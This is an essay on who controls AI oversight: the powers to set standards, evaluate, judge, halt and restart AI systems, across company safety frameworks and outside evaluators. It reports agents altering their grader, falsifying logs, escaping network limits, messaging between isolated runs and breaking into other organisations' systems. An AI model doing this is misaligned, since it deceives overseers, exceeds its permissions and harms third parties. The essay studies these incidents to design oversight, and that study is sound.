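# Who controls the supervisor in AI oversight: the power to judge and to halt AI systems

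## What does it take to supervise an AI system, and who can control the supervisor?

AI oversight is the practice of monitoring AI systems, judging how they behave and stepping in when they behave badly. It includes testing a model before release, monitoring systems already in use, and deciding to switch one off. Much of the research is about the systems themselves, for instance whether a test can reveal what a model can do, or whether a system will shut down when ordered to. The institutional side of the subject is about the people and organisations in charge of oversight. A company that builds an AI model may also test it, decide whether it has passed and decide when to sell it. If the company brings in an outsider for part of this work, it may well choose and pay that outsider and provide their access to the model.

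A supervisor is a person, organisation or AI model that watches an AI system to judge its conduct. The developer is the company that builds a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use; one firm can be both. Supervision matters more as companies adopt AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as file systems, browsers and payment services. An agent can use these tools to act on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's mistake does no damage until somebody relies on it.

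### Five powers and one deleted folder

Supervising an AI system takes five powers. The first is to set the standard the system must meet. The second is to evaluate the system, which means gathering evidence on what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. The third is to adjudicate, which means deciding from that evidence whether the system has met the standard or broken it. The fourth is halting power, the authority and practical ability to stop a training run, a release or a running system. The fifth is to allow a restart after a halt.

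In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to delete old documents. The firm rents the model from a developer, runs it inside its own program, and keeps everything on a cloud company's servers. One night the agent gets a folder path wrong and deletes a customer's tax records.

Whether the agent broke a rule depends on who wrote the rule. If the firm told it to remove documents "no longer needed", the agent arguably did as instructed. But the customer's contract may promise to keep her records for seven years, and the developer has its own terms of use. Whoever drafts the standard can decide much of a later dispute in advance. The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem. It requires the deployer of a "high-risk" system (an agent that tidies folders would probably not count as one) to monitor the system against its instructions for use. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points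 out in *The Law of Stop* that the system's provider writes those instructions.

The customer will probably notice first, when she looks for a tax return and finds nothing. She can see the damage more clearly than anyone, but she cannot see what caused it. The firm has the logs, but they are only as reliable as whatever writes them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. The paper concludes that the system watching an agent should write the record, never the agent itself.

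Someone must then rule on what went wrong. Perez notes that a model only emits a request, which the program around it must carry out. So the firm can blame the developer's model for naming the wrong folder, and the developer can blame the firm's program for having permission to delete it. A court might eventually settle this, but that morning the firm makes the ruling, even though it may owe the customer compensation. Perez calls the legal version of this a "self-judging trigger": the law sets a threshold for intervention and leaves the regulated party to decide whether it has crossed it.

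Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different parties control these sites, and a halt at one may not stop the agent. The firm can cut the agent's access to the file store, but the program may retry or find another route. The developer can stop the model from answering, but instructions already issued may still go through. The cloud company can shut down the program's server, but the program can start again elsewhere. The customer can't take any of these steps, and halting the agent at any site won't restore her files.

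By noon the firm has corrected the path and wants the agent back at work. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence is required. So the firm itself decides whether the repair is good enough, while its backlog grows. Authorising a restart is a power in its own right, because a halt isn't binding if the halted party can lift it at will.

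### Judge and party

Lawyers have long objected to this kind of arrangement on the principle that nobody should be the judge in their own cause. A Roman imperial decree laid down the rule in 376, and it applies even without proof of misconduct. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor could not sit in a case brought by a canal company in which he owned shares, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. James Madison explained the rule in *Federalist 10* (1787), one of his essays defending the draft US Constitution. He argued that a man's interest biases his judgment and may corrupt his integrity, and that a body of men is, if anything, less fit than one man to be judge and party at once. In *Federalist 51* (1788) he applied the objection to the design of government, arguing that each branch should have the legal means to resist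 the others and a personal motive to do so. He also warned that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

The rule is harder to apply to AI than it was in the canal case, where another judge could hear the company's claim. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually learns what the model can do before anyone else, and most fully. Perez describes this as a conundrum, because the party best placed to evaluate the system also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running. Disqualifying the developer would leave the judgment to someone who knows less, unless somebody compels the developer to hand over what it knows.

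### Where the supervisor comes from

Madison's remark about pay is a reason to ask where a supervisor comes from as well as what it is allowed to do. To learn where it comes from, we can ask who appoints it, who pays it, who trains or equips it, and who can dismiss it.

Suppose that, after the lost records, the bookkeeping firm hires an outside auditor for its agents. The firm picks the auditor from a list of bidders, pays it by annual contract, shows it the logs through a dashboard the firm built, and can decline to renew. The auditor works for a different company and may be honest, but "the firm" is still the answer to every question about who controls it, except who trained its staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a shorter test: "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They also cite NASA, where software that could kill astronauts is checked by a separate team with separate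 managers and a separate budget, because independence in only one of these respects is not enough.

Equipment is the hardest of the four to fix. A new funding rule can change who pays the supervisor, and a fixed term can protect it against dismissal. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that even the supervisor they propose, with its own funds and the authority to stop certain actions, would need the laboratory for access and for the expertise to interpret what it sees. Many of the people qualified for the job have worked for a laboratory or will in the future. Provenance is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone describing a supervisor honestly would state which ties remain.

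The supervisor may be an AI model. An agent can work through far more files in a night than a person could check the next day, so a firm that wants every action reviewed will be tempted to have a second model read the log. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes an organisation in which one executive agent runs operations, another oversees the evidence, and audit agents report to a CEO agent and, where necessary, to human overseers. Developers foresee a similar role for AI in their own safety work. According to the severe-risk policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as quoted by Perez, once AI research is automated, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the risk assessments and might also be highly capable of obscuring evidence.

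The company that develops an AI system often also develops the model that watches it. It trains the supervisor, writes its instructions, pays for the computing it runs on, and can replace it at any time by loading a different version. If the company buys the watching model from a rival developer instead, it no longer controls the training, but it still picks the model, instructs it and can drop it. A second model also may not provide an independent opinion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the ancient rule that one witness is no witness, and they count one model checking another as a single witness. The extent to which AI judges make the same mistakes has to be measured.

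One response is to give the supervising model broad visibility but very few powers. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) describes a design for organisations built around AI agents, in which a supervisor can sample work, inspect the records, raise a flag and halt a narrowly defined task. It cannot approve work, rewrite it or impose its own replacement. Of the five powers, it can evaluate and halt, but a separate reviewer makes the final ruling. This is meant to stop a supervisor from certifying its own output. According to the paper, separating information blocks only the most direct kind of self-validation and does not guarantee independent judgment.

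### Separate on paper

One party can gather the powers of supervision in two ways. In formal concentration, one body openly holds several of them, as the bookkeeping firm did. In concentration through dependence, separate bodies hold the powers but depend on one party for their pay, appointment, tools or access. Madison warned against the gradual gathering of several powers in one department and, separately, against one department's control over another's pay. An organisation chart shows formal concentration, but finding dependence requires reading contracts, budgets and access rules.

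*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) divides the judging of a company's AI systems among three groups. Engineering and product teams produce the evidence, internal audit and similar functions verify it, and boards or governance committees set the thresholds and settle conflicts. The stated purpose of this division, which is modeled on financial audit, is to prevent the concentration of authority. It should catch honest errors, and it makes it harder for engineers to approve their own work without proper scrutiny. But because all three groups belong to the same company, it gives much less protection when the company as a whole wants a particular answer.

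*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* argues that evidence is weaker when the working agents, the logging, the keys that secure the records, and the audit all sit inside one trust domain (roughly, a set of systems under common control). For small teams that cannot support a full hierarchy, it proposes substitutes such as separate keys, external audit services, and observers who can read the records but not change them.

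*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which outside bodies would test AI products and report what they find. Standards bodies would write the criteria, and regulators, courts, insurers and purchasers would decide what the findings mean for releasing or using a product. A fund administrator would select and pay the evaluator for each job, so companies could no longer choose their own. This design addresses both formal concentration and dependence, at least with respect to the company. But the fund, though governed separately, would sit inside the body that designates evaluators and punishes poor work, so evaluators would have reason to care how separate that governance was. Every supervisor depends on somebody, and Rosenbacke and colleagues openly accept that there is no final checker.

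### Able to stop, and in a position to stop

Separating powers does not ensure that anyone will use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the practical ability to monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, since nobody can halt a system without a working way to stop it, but that mechanism offers little protection if nobody is in a position to use it. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which gives them a stake in the recommendations, but the distinction holds without them.

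Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires that a model never resist correction or shutdown. The rule governs the model's behaviour but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, leaves open who has the power to shut it down and who decides to use that power. The OpenAI incident shows that even a company with full access can be late to understand what its agents are doing. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

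An escalator accident illustrates this gap. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee halted the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but there was a working button both times. The riders in February also had the authority and plenty of time to press it. They lacked something closer to accountability for failing to act, which is another element in the definition of control that Rosenbacke and colleagues use.

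Perez identifies four dimensions of halting a system. Technical affordances are what people can physically interrupt, how fast, and at what risk, since a sudden halt can itself do harm. Interruption authority is who may order the halt, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies the halt. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence. These vary a good deal between technologies.

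| Dimension | Escalator | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted | The whole machine, at once | A train, with effects on others across the network | Parts of the system; a halt at one site leaves others running |
| Who may do it | Anyone present | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
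| What evidence justifies it | A hazard in plain sight | Signals that the rulebook assigns to each role | Largely the regulated firm's own judgment, on evidence the system may corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts | Any bystander's | Passengers' and staff's | Divided among developer, deployer and user, with no legal means of combining it |

The bookkeeping firm's customer is weakest on standing. She saw the damage first, as a train passenger may be the first to see a door close on somebody's coat. The passenger can use an alarm that the railway's rules require trained staff to respond to, whereas the customer can write to the firm, which will decide how much weight to give her letter.

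## Who can stop an AI system inside the companies that build and use it?

The developer whose model the bookkeeping firm rented makes the same kinds of decisions as the firm, but on a far larger scale. It decides whether to train a model, release it and withdraw it, and it mostly follows rules it wrote itself. Frontier developers publish these rules as safety frameworks. A framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and commits the company to certain steps once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

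### Two people at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the final decision on training and releasing models to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy. As part of this decision, they judge whether the company's Risk Report is adequate. Specialists at the company write this report every three to six months, and it covers the dangers its models pose, the safeguards against them, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the officer then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the directors.

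| Power | Who holds it under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The chief executive and the officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
| Evaluating | Company specialists, with outside tests where the company thinks them appropriate |
| Adjudicating | The chief executive and the officer; in one situation the board and the Trust must also approve |
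| Halting | The officer approves decisions on development and release; the company may pause whenever it sees fit |
| Allowing a restart | No separate procedure |

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. Any company in a race will find this argument tempting, so requiring their approval makes sense. But the requirement applies only if someone decides that the argument played a major role, and under the policy the officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret it.

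The officer's position is hard to assess because the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, or on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a model of internal authority based on a rocket launch, in which the launch director asks every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Anthropic's wording might give the officer that kind of veto, or it might mean that the officer and the chief executive talk until they agree, which would give the chief executive an advantage as head of the company.

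Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. (Until July the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, and they now get a version with minimal redactions.)

Timing also limits what the board can stop. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it can release a model between reports. It promises a separate published analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but it doesn't promise a board vote. For some models that it uses only internally, the company considers in the next Risk Report whether the decision was reasonable, by which time the model may have been in use for months.

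Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing shows that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

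Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release that is days away. Since a policy revision in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). These tools are quicker, but neither lets the Trust halt a release.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The policy used to contain a stronger promise that Anthropic would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise.

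In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) explained why. The company had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, but it was not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards intended for later models were probably beyond what any single company could achieve. The post cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

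In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Unlike Ulysses, whose crew was under orders to ignore him, Anthropic could release itself, and its pledge lasted only until its own board approved a new version.

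The pledge was also looser than many readers thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. The first let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course for imminent catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic itself always decided whether a trigger had been met. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied the stricter safeguards where "we determine" that a model requires them, and allowed interim measures if the company couldn't put them in place at once.

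One argument for the rewrite bears directly on the concentration of powers. Under the old policy, a ruling that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards or to pause. The company therefore had a reason not to make that ruling, as Williams and Freund note. The rewrite eases this conflict of interest by attaching fewer consequences to the ruling. Anthropic could instead have let somebody else make it. In its own recommendations for the industry, the company describes governance by third parties, who would judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, as probably the best arrangement.

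Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates why the power to define a standard matters. On 10 February 2026, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold then in force. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, set at roughly the higher level. Revisions in April and July changed the definition again.

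The threshold is now crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Under the July revision, it remains uncrossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which has proved difficult to define. The two people who propose the definition also apply it, though each change may well be an improvement.

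Anthropic's remaining duty to stop is conditional. The company commits to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match their safeguards. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a competitor that cannot make that argument. Even the first lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so Anthropic can end the halt based on its own view of the market. A clarification in April confirmed that Anthropic may still pause in any other circumstances.

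Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, because they had never thought an actual pause likely and prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or explain away. They still criticise the reliance on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have required board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability, which would have been a small burden. That seems right, because even if competition explains why a company won't promise to stop, it doesn't explain why two people should make the decision and tell the board afterwards.

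### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar division. OpenAI sets the thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. This gives OpenAI's directors a clearer power to overrule than Anthropic's policy gives its directors, although they too depend on management for most of what they know. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

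The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have committees judge whether a model is safe enough to release. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe to release. The company can generally release the model only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the company that would sell the model also appoints the people who judge it, and it has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

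The three companies differ mainly in how many insiders must agree. None of these frameworks lets an outsider make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of authority

A framework describes how a company makes decisions about situations it knows of. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI did not know what some of its agents were doing. From May to July, agents in its training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be isolated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to a UN scientific panel's account, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

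When engineers saw the first signs in May, well before the July audit, a stop order would have meant interrupting expensive work over a few odd connections. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who suspects a problem can pull a cord to stop production before explaining why, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI developer with the same rule would have to accept false alarms, perhaps many, because odd traffic is common in large computer networks. But if engineers need an explanation before they can stop anything, an agent can delay the stop by hiding its tracks.

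OpenAI also made the decision to restart the evaluations, relying on its own judgment that the problem was fixed. It had rebuilt the service that the agents had been using to communicate and wiped their message board. Within days of the restart, the agents had a new board running. The repair had removed one channel without addressing whatever led the agents to look for channels.

By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and halted the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A later outside investigation found that some 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face could protect its own machines but could not shut down agents running elsewhere, and OpenAI, which could, did not yet know that its agents were the attackers. Nobody lacked legal permission to act, but nothing obliged anyone to quickly connect the company that knew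 of the attack with the one that could stop it at the source.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems from a test environment run by a third party. Again, the incidents were discovered only after they had happened.

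### When the companies stopped themselves

Both companies then used their power to halt. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI decided to pause after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and it also decided when to resume.

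On 31 August, Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then it had disclosed the break-ins by its own models. Here too, the company made the decisions itself and could reverse them.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's summary of the company's report. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause of all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and of all their use of tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In either case, the evidence came from inside OpenAI. The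 company promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders can't check that confidence against any published standard. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

Late in September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding it back must have come at a considerable cost to the company.

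These halts are evidence that a company will sometimes stop itself. A developer that finds its agents in another company's servers has strong reasons to act, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. But the halts are weaker evidence about the cases that matter most for designing oversight, in which the warning is ambiguous, the public hasn't heard about it, and a rival is about to release. Those cases leave little trace whether or not the company stops.

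Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to disclose an identifiable person behind each consequential decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. By that standard, the 2026 halts show that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop, but reveal little about how often somebody inside objected and was overruled.

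### The provider knows the model, the deployer knows the job

Most organisations that use AI agents didn't build the underlying model. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that these organisations, the deployers, should have the final say over what an agent does, rather than the model's provider.

Wang sees a case for giving the provider control when the worry is a catastrophe, because the provider knows how its model was trained, what it did in tests and how it might fail. But a provider doesn't know a particular customer's contracts, local law or chain of approval. It can judge that a model is safe enough to sell without knowing whether the model should send this payment to this supplier today. Giving the provider control over such actions would create what Wang calls "authority without consequence", because the bank or hospital that uses the agent has to answer for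 the result. Wang therefore proposes that providers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and that deployers decide whether an agent may take a particular high-impact action.

To put this into practice, Wang recommends the Proof-Carrying Agent Actions design, which attaches a record to each important action. The deployer checks whether the action is permissible, opens it, records the assumptions behind it, approves or refuses it, and afterwards records the outcome. The record belongs to the deployer and doesn't depend on the provider's software. At the bookkeeping firm, a check before the deletion might have caught the wrong folder path, and the firm would at least have known who approved the deletion.

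The division of labour is sensible, but some of the reasoning for it is weaker than the conclusion. Wang compares the two models on six criteria. The provider does better on the ability to see dangers at the frontier, and the deployer does better on the other five. Two of those five, portability between software systems and a complete record of each action, are also selling points of the recommended design, and Wang is affiliated with a company, Ond Holdings. A reader who gave more weight to early warning of catastrophe could reach a different answer from the same comparison.

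Wang also cites public frameworks for support. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is meant for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and Singapore's guidance on agents holds deployers accountable. The EU's AI Act gives more of a role to the provider, which specifies the human oversight, but leaves deployers free to organise that oversight. These frameworks give deployers responsibilities, but it doesn't follow that deployers have final authority. For example, a law can hold a hospital responsible for how it uses a machine while leaving the manufacturer in control of whether the machine works at all.

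The harder problem is that the deployer bears only some of the consequences of an agent's actions. The bookkeeping firm may owe compensation, but its customer lost her tax records. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, Wang's two candidates for authority, and the victim was neither. If authority should follow consequences, the argument also supports giving some of it to customers and bystanders, but Wang's proposal gives it only to the organisation that authorises the action.

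A deployer also has the final say only when it refuses to let an agent act. It can't make the provider keep the model running. When Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026, in response to a government order, deployers had no say. A deployer may also decide to stop an agent but have no effective way to do it. Perez studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about four-fifths of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical capacity for one. Cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions call for some caution.

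A deployer with a working switch still has to decide which employees may use it. The team that runs the agent knows it best and will notice trouble first, but that team's targets depend on the agent. For Rosenbacke and colleagues, an effective challenge comes before the decision, from somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. The bookkeeping firm might therefore give the switch to whoever handles client complaints as well as to the manager with the backlog. Some of the stops would be unnecessary. The manager could still object, but the agent would already be off.

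## What can outside evaluators see, publish and stop?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also pledged to let outsiders, known in the field as embedded evaluators, work inside Anthropic and report on its risks. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices and use its internal systems, whereas ordinary outside testers get a nearly finished model for a week or two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

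Until then, outside evaluators had been working in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio got four days and cut back its tests. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work in. The standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

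More days of testing at the end of development would not have fixed everything. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running, and an outsider can't test those by questioning the model. Apollo therefore wanted outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

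On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that the companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and NDTV Profit described the Accord as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI later chose their own evaluators.

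### METR at Anthropic

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree terms, and their main disagreement was over publication. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since the way a company trains its models is valuable to competitors. The same information may also be the best evidence of how risky the models are, so the two sides can disagree in good faith about whether to publish it. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

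On 14 October, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, it said evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the training code.

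Anthropic announced its own terms a day later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

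Anthropic has given up the right to veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require METR to redact material before publication, but only within narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR also promised, in a comment to Reuters for *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report.

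Few evaluators will get terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute publicly. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, so Anthropic can still block publication of an outside opinion on one of the most serious dangers it deals with. Anthropic has told SecureBio that it will consider wider rights after the review.

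Accenture's access and publication rights are less clear. In mid-September Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, with what NPR described as employee-like access. A month later Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison works for access, since a resident inspector sees things that a visitor would miss, but not for authority. A bank can't decline the inspection, and its inspectors report to a public body that can order it to change course, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it.

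### What readers of the reports can check

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, all begun under earlier, looser arrangements. This work gives some idea of how much the terms matter.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only some wording and a point of method during the company's check, not any conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though readers couldn't have known about a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

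The second was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding some fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they were very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

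This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the missing evidence was commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also stressed that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence, many of which he shares.

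The roadmap argument is serious, because a race between developers is part of the danger METR was trying to measure. But it has no obvious limit, since nearly any good evidence about what speeds up AI research would help a competitor speed up, and a company could always find a responsible reason to redact it. The October terms are narrower, but Anthropic's announcement gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and METR's assessment drew on that kind of information.

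A reader of the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the central point. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had worried about such reliance in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the science is not yet developed enough to justify terms like "auditing" and "verifying". Developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Readers can trust a financial audit without seeing every invoice because accounting rules are public and well tested. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and Cotra doubts that the field can develop them if the evidence stays private.

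### Four evaluators at OpenAI

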